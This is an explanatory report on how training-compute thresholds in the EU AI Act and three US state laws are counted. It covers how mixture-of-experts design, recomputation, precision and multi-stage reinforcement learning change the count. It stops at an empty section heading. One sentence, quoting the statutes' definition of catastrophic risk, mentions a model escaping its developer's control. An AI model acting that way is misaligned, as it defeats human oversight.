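# How model architecture and training methods affect compute-based legal definitions of frontier AI models

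## The legal definitions and how training compute is counted

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, able to write, program and answer questions across many subjects. The European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that place special duties on the companies developing such models, chiefly to assess the risk of very large harms and to publish how they manage it. These laws identify frontier models mainly by how much arithmetic their training took. Each sets a threshold number of operations, and a model whose training exceeded it falls under the stricter rules.

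The training compute count depends on how engineers build a model as well as on how capable the model is. A developer can send each piece of text through only part of the model, train in several stages, start from an older model, use a larger model to write the training data, or leave some of the computation until the model is in use. Each of these choices can change the count without changing the model's abilities to the same degree.

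### Operations, parameters and tokens

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a developer uses to produce a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are named after the format computers use to store numbers with a fractional part. FLOP is a count, but people often confuse it with FLOP/s, operations per second, which is a speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law treats a model as frontier or as posing systemic risk.

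Training compute totals are so large that they are usually written as powers of ten; 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. If a developer had 10,000 chips that each completed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, together they would perform 4 × 10^18 per second. Running continuously, they would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290.

Two further quantities, the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens it processes during training, determine how much arithmetic a training run needs. Parameters are the numerical weights that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the training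 program adjusts the parameters to make the right token more likely.

### The standard estimate for a dense model

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. For such a model there is a short formula for training compute:

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. The factor of six is the number of operations per parameter for each token the model processes in training.

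In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction. Most of its parameters are weights in large tables called matrices. Each layer multiplies every weight in its matrix by one of the incoming numbers and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter per token.

In the backward pass, the computer compares the prediction with the actual next token and works back through the layers to find where the error came from. At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which it uses to continue the calculation in the previous layer, and how the error depends on the layer's weights, which determines how to adjust them. Each of these two calculations takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so the backward pass takes four operations. The forward pass takes two, which brings the total to six operations per weight per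 token, or 6ND for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that the company released in July 2024, is a convenient test because Meta published the figures. It has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This agrees with the total Meta gave. The formula leaves out some arithmetic, notably the step in which the model compares tokens with one another, which requires more computation as the text gets longer. In a large dense model processing texts of moderate length, that step adds little to the total.

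A more important limit is that 6ND covers only a single training run. It leaves out experiments, abandoned attempts and later stages of training unless they are added separately. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute, and that published estimates typically cover only the final pretraining run. The compute counted under a statute can therefore be larger than the figure in a press report about the same model.

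Because C is a product, a developer can reach the same total with a smaller model by training it on more text. A dense model with 405 billion parameters reaches 10^25 operations after about 4.1 trillion tokens, while one with 70 billion parameters needs about 24 trillion. To reach 10^26, Meta would have had to train its 405-billion-parameter model on about 41 trillion tokens, more than two and a half times as many as it used.

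### The thresholds in the law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set the first legal compute threshold. It required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also used the 10^26 threshold, as do all three of the state laws that followed.

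The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, a general-purpose AI model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Recital 111, in the European Commission's edition, says this count includes activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Recitals are numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law and guide their interpretation, but are not binding by themselves. Synthetic data is training data written by a model, and fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.

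A second, much lower European threshold is used to determine whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. Because the Act defines that term only broadly, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative criterion of training compute above 10^23 operations, together with the ability to generate text or speech, or to produce images or video from text. In exceptional cases, the definition excludes a model that meets this criterion, such as one trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech, or includes a model trained with less than 10^23 that proves widely capable. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

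California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, produces a general range of outputs and can do many different tasks. The statute counts compute from the original training run and from any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and adjusting it towards the better ones.

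New York and Illinois copied this sentence word for word. It appears in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that replaced the first version of the state's RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. The similarity is deliberate, at least in New York. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that Governor Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and that the March 2026 amendments brought it into line with California's law.

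| Law | Compute line | What the count includes | Effect of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | Cumulative computation; recital 111 lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | Presumption of systemic risk | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 |
| European Commission guidelines | More than 10^23, plus ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Training compute as the guidelines define it | Indication that the model is general-purpose | Published 18 July 2025; not binding |
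| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Model is a frontier model; heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Same structure and same revenue test | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
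| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Same structure and same revenue test | Takes effect 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Some differences in wording affect what is counted. The American texts include integer operations, so a developer cannot lower the count by doing part of the arithmetic in whole numbers, whereas the European text refers only to floating-point operations. The European recital names synthetic data generation, which the state laws do not mention. Under the state laws, the count "shall include" certain stages, but the laws do not list what is excluded or define "material", so a reader cannot tell from the statute alone whether, for example, an abandoned run counts.

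### What follows on each side of the line

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of any general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. According to the European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.

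The EU's 10^25 threshold allows exceptions in both directions. A provider whose model exceeds it can contest the classification under a procedure described in the guidelines. The Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can also amend the threshold. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, companies that modify somebody else's model face a separate test of whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

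The three American laws combine a fixed compute threshold with a test of the developer's size. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to train one, is a "frontier developer". In California and New York, the definition covers a person who has used or intends to use the required computing power, so the status can begin long before a training run passes 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. New York originally planned to measure a developer's size by compute too, but according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure.

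Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model that includes the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The three laws define that risk in nearly identical terms, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

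A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it secures the model's weights and when it brings in outside evaluators. It must summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of the models. New York and Illinois give frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and require large ones to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit from 2028. In both states, civil penalties for breaking these rules reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only large frontier developers face these penalties, though smaller companies that train a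 model above 10^26 operations still have duties.

A company whose models all stay at or below 10^26 operations has none of these obligations under the state laws, regardless of its revenue or its models' capabilities. None of the three statutes lets an official designate an individual model, as the European Commission can. The closest provision is in the Illinois act, which encourages but does not require frontier developers to report safety incidents involving foundation models below the threshold.

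Pretraining alone for Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 times the compute of the European threshold and 38 per cent of the American one. A provider that placed an identical new model on the European market today would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk, but the model would not count as a frontier model in California.

### Where parameter counts appear

Parameter count was a popular measure of a model's size before compute was. Several of the legal texts mention parameters, but none sets a parameter threshold that is enough on its own to bind a developer.

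Executive Order 14110 came closest, as its reporting duties attached to the category "dual-use foundation model", which it defined partly as a model containing "at least tens of billions of parameters". The definition also required broad training data and the potential for serious risk to security or public health. It has had no legal effect since the order was revoked in January 2025.

Under recital 98 of the EU Act, models "with at least a billion of parameters", trained on a large amount of data, should count as displaying significant generality. A recital creates no obligation, but the European Commission derived its 10^23 criterion from this one, reasoning that developers typically use roughly 10^23 operations to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. Under the 6ND formula, a model of that size reaches 10^23 only at about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more text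 than Meta used for a model four hundred times the size. A developer could thus train a one-billion-parameter model on, say, five trillion tokens, fit the words of the recital reasonably well and remain far below the Commission's figure. The Commission had proposed a lower value in its public consultation, but raised it because the examples below 10^23 were research models from non-commercial groups, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

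Annex XIII of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists seven criteria that the Commission is legally bound to take into account when it designates a model as posing systemic risk. In order, they are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, reach in the internal market and the number of registered end-users. The annex sets no threshold for parameters, and the Commission can weigh a high parameter count against the other six criteria. The annex also does not specify whether to count every parameter stored in the model or only those that the model uses on a given token, though the two counts are the same for a dense model.

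The American state laws set no threshold for parameter count. They use the word "parameter" only to define "model weight", which appears in their rules on theft and unauthorised access.

### Why legislators chose compute

The original case for compute was largely practical. A legislator who wants to catch dangerous models before release cannot wait for test results, because there is nothing to test until training is well advanced. A developer, however, knows roughly how many operations a run will take before it starts, because it has to reserve chips and fix the size of the model and the data set in advance. The EU's duty to notify before training ends relies on this. Afterwards, an outsider can check the figure from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, within error margins that depend on the method. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists estimation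 before training and verification after it among the main attractions of the measure, together with its objectivity and its link to cost. Because large training runs are expensive, a compute threshold keeps the rules away from small firms and universities. The European Commission estimated that a training run of 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of euros, and California's legislature stated in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The Commission also judged it not feasible to draw up a precise list of the capabilities that make a model general-purpose. Limits on parameters and data would have required two numbers, whereas compute is roughly proportional to their product and requires only one. Even so, supporters did not present compute as a measurement of danger. The same law journal article recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers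 closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it, and recital 111 describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

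## Mixture-of-experts models: active and total parameters

In a dense model, the number of parameters determines both how much memory the model takes up and how much arithmetic it does on each token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small selected part of its parameters on each token, so engineers quote both its total parameters (all the weights it stores) and its active parameters (the weights it uses on any one token). In the leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the total is often 20 or 30 times the active number. The estimate of training compute changes by the same factor depending on which number is used in the formula.

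### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention step compares a token with the ones before it and draws information from them. A feed-forward block, made up of large matrices, then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this block with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a small component, the router, that selects among them.

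DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good example because its developer published the details. Its router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the calculation, which runs as follows for a token represented by a list of numbers u:

1. The router stores a list of numbers for every expert. It multiplies u by each list, entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1.
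2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Those eight experts process u. The other 248 do nothing for this token.
4. The router divides each of the eight scores by their sum, which gives weights g that add up to one.
5. The layer adds the weighted outputs to the output of a shared expert, which processes every token, and to u itself.

Output = u + shared(u) + g₁E₁(u) + … + g₈E₈(u)

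Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which wastes the rest. DeepSeek's engineers corrected for this by adding a small adjustable number to each expert's score when the router selects experts. After every training step, the program lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

More recent models select an even smaller share of their experts. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, uses 16 of the 896 experts in a layer for each token. Based on the dimensions in *GC-MoE K3* (2026), an engineering paper on running the model, each expert has about 33 million weights, so the 896 experts have 29.6 billion. The 16 selected experts have 528 million weights, and two shared experts add 132 million. The router and the matrices that compress and re-expand the token's numbers add less than 60 million. Each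 token therefore uses about 0.7 billion of the layer's nearly 30 billion weights, or one in 41. The router accounts for less than one per cent of the arithmetic done with the weights used.

### Two answers for DeepSeek-V3

An expert that the router does not select for a token is not used in the forward pass. It therefore contributes nothing to the error on that token, and the backward pass has no gradient to calculate for it. The six operations per parameter per token therefore apply only to active parameters. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, a study from Apple, by adding up the operations in each component of their models and comparing the total with six times active parameters times tokens. The ratio stayed close to one at every level of sparsity (the share of experts that a token leaves unused).

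The memory a mixture-of-experts model needs depends on its total parameters, because the next token may need any of the experts and the computer has to keep them all in memory. One copy of Kimi K3's 2.78 trillion parameters in 16-bit numbers takes about 5.56 terabytes, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese news article on how Moonshot trained the model. Training needs several times more memory, because the system must also store the corrections to each weight.

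DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With active parameters, the formula gives:

C = 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 3 per cent of the American one. With total parameters, the result is 18 times larger and well above the European threshold:

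6 × (6.71 × 10^11) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25

DeepSeek's chips could not have performed the larger number of operations. The company reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on Nvidia's H800, or about 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. A total of 6.0 × 10^25 operations would have required each chip to perform 6.2 × 10^15 per second, roughly three times its peak speed for 8-bit numbers. The smaller figure requires 3.4 × 10^14 per second, an ordinary rate for this chip.

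The larger figure is the computation needed to train a hypothetical dense model with 671 billion parameters on the same text. If DeepSeek had given each layer 512 experts and still selected eight, the total parameter count would have nearly doubled, but the training computation would have hardly changed. A rule based on total parameters would therefore measure the memory needed to hold a model. The American and European thresholds refer to computation used in training, so the active count is the right one for them.

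Meta's dense model Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to pretrain, which puts it above the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V3 falls below the threshold because its pretraining took less than a tenth as much compute, yet DeepSeek reported that it outperformed the other open models of its time. Sparsity explains only part of the gap in compute, because DeepSeek also had different data and later training methods.

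### Open-weight models of 2026

DeepSeek has continued to publish parameter and token counts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Pro and Flash, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) covers a successor from September. Moonshot published these counts for an earlier model in *Kimi K2* (2025), but not for Kimi K3.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | 6 × active × tokens | 6 × total × tokens |
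|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
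| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | Not published | Unknown | Unknown |

By this estimate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes within 3 per cent of the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, a margin of about 3 × 10^23. The formula leaves out post-training and part of the attention step, so a full count could well exceed the threshold. V4.1-Flash needed less than half of V4-Pro's pretraining compute, although DeepSeek rates the two base models as comparable in knowledge, reasoning and coding. The company credits better training data as well as the design.

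V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per token when it processes a prompt and 16 billion when it generates text, because most of the prompt can skip the second half of the layers. Pretraining uses both halves because the model has to predict every token, so 16 billion is the appropriate active count for pretraining.

Kimi K3's training compute can only be estimated from its active parameters and an assumed amount of training text. With 104 billion active parameters, it would reach 10^25 operations after 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 after 160 trillion. If Moonshot used as much text as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, the total would be about 2.1 × 10^25, above the European threshold and far below the American one. Before the technical report appeared, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that the model had 50 billion active parameters, which would have placed it just under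 the European threshold with the same amount of text.

### How much a sparse model gains at equal compute

Researchers measure the effect of sparsity by training sparse and dense models with the same number of operations and comparing their loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token. Abnar and colleagues trained models in which between 0 and 98 per cent of the experts were inactive, using budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 operations. At every budget, loss fell as sparsity rose, provided that total parameters could grow. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but used fewer per token, so they could be trained on more text with the same compute. When total parameters were held fixed, more sparsity reduced loss only up to a point, and for models of up to about 500 million parameters a dense design was best at most budgets.

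*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) fits a formula that predicts loss to more than 280 training runs, with models of up to 5 billion total parameters. For a training budget of 10^22 operations, the best dense model under this formula has 18.8 billion parameters and is trained on 89 billion tokens. The best mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts per layer has 12.2 billion active parameters, is trained on 137 billion tokens, and has a lower predicted loss. The team also trained a dense model and two mixture-of-experts models, all with 1.1 billion total parameters and the same training compute. The mixture-of-experts models reached a lower loss than the dense model and, once trained, needed 36 and 61 per cent fewer operations per token. Models with the same total parameters and training compute can therefore differ in quality.

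The most direct measurement of the gain comes from *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company Ant Group. It defines "efficiency leverage" as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a sparse model needs. The team trained over 300 models, fitted a formula for this ratio, and tested it on a larger pair: Ling-mini-beta, a sparse model with 0.85 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. Training on the same trillion tokens took about 5 × 10^21 operations for the sparse model and 3.7 × 10^22 for the dense one, roughly seven times as many. Their final losses differed by less than 0.01, and the sparse model averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense one.

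The sparse model was weaker on some tasks than its average score suggests. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 35.7, while the dense model scored 48.0. Abnar and colleagues similarly found that sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than denser ones with the same loss. They suspect this is because sparser models do less computation per token during inference, but they did not establish it.

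The factor of seven may differ at the scale of the legal thresholds. Tian and colleagues found that the advantage grows with training compute, which suggests a larger gain for frontier models. An earlier study concluded that the advantage shrinks as models grow, but they attribute that result to the study's fixed data set, which they say left the sparse models undertrained. However, even their own dense comparison model used less than 1/200 of the compute at the EU threshold.

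A shortage of training text could also limit the gain. Sparse models do best with more text per active parameter than dense models, and developers of very large models may have to repeat text during training. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares dense and sparse models with equal active parameters and reports that the sparse ones overfit more to repeated data, learning the particular text instead of patterns that carry over to new text. The amount of text also mattered at the smallest scale in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), where sparse models with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense ones after 200 million training tokens but better after 4 billion.

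Hardware sets a firmer limit on sparsity. In the Amazon study *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) fitted a new formula to models of up to 79 billion total parameters. For a fixed number of operations, the best model was always the sparsest in their range, with 98.5 per cent of its parameters inactive. They then applied a more realistic constraint, a cluster of four Nvidia servers running for five days. Very sparse models keep chips waiting for memory and for one another, and above 96 per cent sparsity the cluster could not finish the planned arithmetic in time. Under this constraint, a more moderate sparsity was best. A developer who wants to stay under a compute threshold therefore has good reason to make a model sparser, but doing so requires more memory and time, which the legal count does not include.

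### Other design choices that affect the count

**Attention over long texts.** The 6ND formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens. In the more detailed formula that Abnar and colleagues use, these comparisons take as many operations as all the weights in a dense layer once the text has eight times as many tokens as there are numbers in the list representing each token. For a list of 7,168 numbers, as in Kimi K3, that happens at about 57,000 tokens. Sparse attention compares each token with only a selection of earlier ones, which lowers the true operation count but does not change the 6ND estimate. At a length of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 27 per cent of the operations per token of the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2, despite having more active parameters.

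To save memory, a developer can discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the arithmetic from six to eight operations per parameter per token. Sarkar and colleagues exclude these repeated operations from their measure of useful work, although the chips perform them. DeepSeek's engineers built fine control over recomputation into the system that trained V4. If they repeated even a tenth of V4-Pro's forward pass, the chips would have performed more than 10^25 operations. The American state laws do not mention recomputation.

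Computers can store a number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8 or 4, and chips typically process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of V3's training. The legal thresholds count an 8-bit multiplication and a 16-bit one as one operation each. Switching to lower-precision arithmetic therefore doesn't change the count, but it makes each operation cheaper, so a developer can reach a threshold for less money.

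Companies sometimes publish operation counts weighted by precision, which can cause confusion. In a chart of the cost of running its models, DeepSeek counts a 16-bit operation as 1, an 8-bit one as 0.5 and a 4-bit one as 0.25. Applying those weights to a training run done entirely in 8 bits would give half the legal total. Precision also complicates estimates from chip-hours. An outsider who assumed that DeepSeek-V3's chips ran at 40 per cent of their 8-bit peak would get 7.7 × 10^24 operations, more than twice the figure from the formula.

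A more radical approach avoids matrix multiplication. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned's note for the law firm Fenwick, describes one such design that researchers had scaled to about 3 billion parameters. If the design replaced each multiplication-addition pair with a single addition, the operation count would fall by only about half, because additions count too.

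Some models send each token through the same layers several times, a form of parameter sharing that Abnar and colleagues describe as "negative sparsity". Each pass adds computation but no parameters, so even an estimate based on the total number of parameters is too low. For example, if a developer trains a 10-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and runs all its layers four times per token, an estimate based on its stored parameters would be 6 × 10^23 operations, but the chips would perform 2.4 × 10^24.

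A model begins by replacing each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it copies from a table. Copying requires no multiplication, so the size of the table has almost no effect on the operation count. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash extends the idea with a memory component called Engram, which holds 196 billion of its 748 billion parameters. Even ordinary embeddings make the active parameter count ambiguous. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 31.7 billion total parameters, of which 3.31 billion are active if the input table is excluded and 3.75 billion if it is included. The lower figure better reflects the amount of arithmetic, but a law that used active parameters would need to specify which count applies.

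### Counting total parameters or a weighted mix

A sparse model has a lower operation count than a dense model of similar ability, and one possible remedy is to use total parameters in the formula. Every sparse model in the table with a published token count would then exceed the EU threshold, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash would also exceed the American one. Total parameters are also easy to verify for an open-weight model, because anyone can count them in the published files.

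A rule that counts total parameters would also cover models far from the frontier. Ling-mini-beta would count as 1.05 × 10^23 operations, just over the European Commission's guideline for a general-purpose model, while the dense model that matches it would count as 3.7 × 10^22. A model with 100 billion total and 5 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would count as 1.2 × 10^25 operations and be presumed to pose a systemic risk in Europe, although its training took only 6 × 10^23 operations.

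A trigger based only on total parameters, ignoring training data, would be even cruder. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) lists two small open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B with 30.5 billion total parameters and GPT-OSS-20B with 20.9 billion. Both would meet a test of "tens of billions", the phrase in President Biden's revoked executive order, but they use only 3.3 and 3.6 billion parameters per token. The same paper shows how a developer could avoid such a test by cutting a trained sparse model down to a dense one with only as many parameters as the sparse model used per token. Such a trigger would also miss models that reuse their layers and small dense models trained on a lot of text.

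A weighted mix of active and total parameters would give a count between the two. One simple version is the geometric mean, the square root of their product. For DeepSeek-V3, this gives 158 billion parameters and 1.4 × 10^25 operations, above the EU threshold. Kimi K2 and the three newer DeepSeek models in the table would also exceed the threshold. V4-Flash would be the lowest at 1.2 × 10^25, and none of these models would reach 10^26.

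The geometric mean of a mixture-of-experts model's total and active parameters is sometimes close to the size of a dense model that performs equally well, and sometimes well below it. Tian and colleagues cite an early DeepSeek model with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters that performed like a dense model of 7 billion, close to its geometric mean of 6.7 billion. For Ling-mini-beta, the geometric mean is 3.9 billion, but the measured dense equivalent is 6.1 billion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Mixtral 8x7B, a French model from 2023 with 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, matched the quality of the dense Llama 2 70B, although Mixtral's geometric mean is only 25 billion. This last comparison is loose because the two models had different training data.

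A regulator could instead multiply the operation count by a measured efficiency factor. With a factor of seven, DeepSeek-V3 would come to 2.3 × 10^25. But Tian and colleagues found that the factor depends on the share of active experts, the size of each expert and the training budget, so no single number would suit every model, and a formula fitted to one company's small models might not fit another's large ones. The adjusted figure would also be an estimate of capability rather than a count of operations, so an auditor could not check it directly against chip records. It would correct for sparsity but not for better data or training methods, which can matter just as much.

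## Training in several stages and reusing earlier weights

The operation counts given so far for real models cover only pretraining. Developers then train a model in several more stages, and they often build the next model from the last one's weights. The American state laws and recital 111 of the EU's AI Act both include later stages. A model's full total therefore depends on how many operations each stage takes and how much of an earlier model's training counts toward it.

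### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A hypothetical developer pretrains a mixture-of-experts model with 200 billion active parameters (N) on 40 trillion tokens of general text. At six operations per active parameter per token, this takes 4.8 × 10^25 operations.

The developer then continues training on 5 trillion tokens of selected material, such as textbooks, code and mathematics, in a stage engineers often call mid-training. The model still predicts the next token and the program still corrects the weights, so the estimate stays at 6N operations per token. Many developers also use longer texts in this stage to teach the model to handle long documents, which puts 6N further below the true count.

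In instruction tuning, the model trains on examples of requests with good answers, again at 6N operations per token. This stage changes the model's behaviour a great deal, turning a text predictor into an assistant, but it uses far less data than pretraining. Training on ten billion tokens of examples takes 1.2 × 10^22 operations, one four-thousandth of the pretraining total.

Reinforcement learning has a different structure, because the model writes its own training text:

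1. The model writes several attempts at a problem. Each new token takes a forward pass, or about 2N operations. There is no backward pass, since nothing is corrected yet.
2. A scorer rates each attempt. For mathematics or programming, this can be a small program that checks the answer or runs tests, at negligible cost. For open-ended tasks, it is often another language model, called a reward model or grader, which performs about two operations per active parameter of its own for each token it reads.
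3. The training program compares each score with the average for the same problem. It then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. This takes a forward and a backward pass over the attempts, or 6N per token.

If the model writes 30 trillion tokens of attempts, a grader of the same size reads all of them and the developer uses all of them for updates, the stages add up as follows:

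| Stage | Tokens | Operations per token | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 40 trillion | 6N | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| Continued training on selected data | 5 trillion | 6N | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Instruction tuning | 10 billion | 6N | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning: attempts | 30 trillion | 2N | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning: scoring | 30 trillion | 2N | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | 30 trillion | 6N | 3.6 × 10^25 |

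The total is 1.14 × 10^26 operations, above the American threshold. If, for reinforcement learning, the developer counts only the updates, the total falls to 9.0 × 10^25 and the model is not a frontier model under California law.

The gap grows when the developer discards attempts. Many training programs skip problems where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, because there is no difference in score to learn from. Suppose the developer generates and scores 60 trillion tokens and trains on half of them. The updates use as much compute as before, but the full total rises to 1.38 × 10^26. With a grader the same size as the model, updates then make up 43 per cent of the arithmetic in reinforcement learning.

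The three state laws count reinforcement learning without dividing it into parts. Reinforcement learning requires attempts and scores, so on an ordinary reading all three steps count. Recital 111 does not mention reinforcement learning, but it does mention synthetic data generation, and attempts used for training are data generated by a model. Discarded attempts are a harder case under the recital because no model trains on them, although the developer must generate them before knowing which to discard.

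Training the grader is even harder to classify. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, argued in a 2025 article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind that regulatory counts leave out this work entirely. A company may generate millions of responses to train a grader, and the quality of the grader's scores limits what the main model can learn. The article also cites Kimi K2, whose developer used models to write whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. A grader is a separate model with its own weights, so its training does not fit naturally under the phrase "original training run" in the state laws. It fits better under the recital's wording, which covers activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities.

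### Published ratios of reinforcement learning to pretraining

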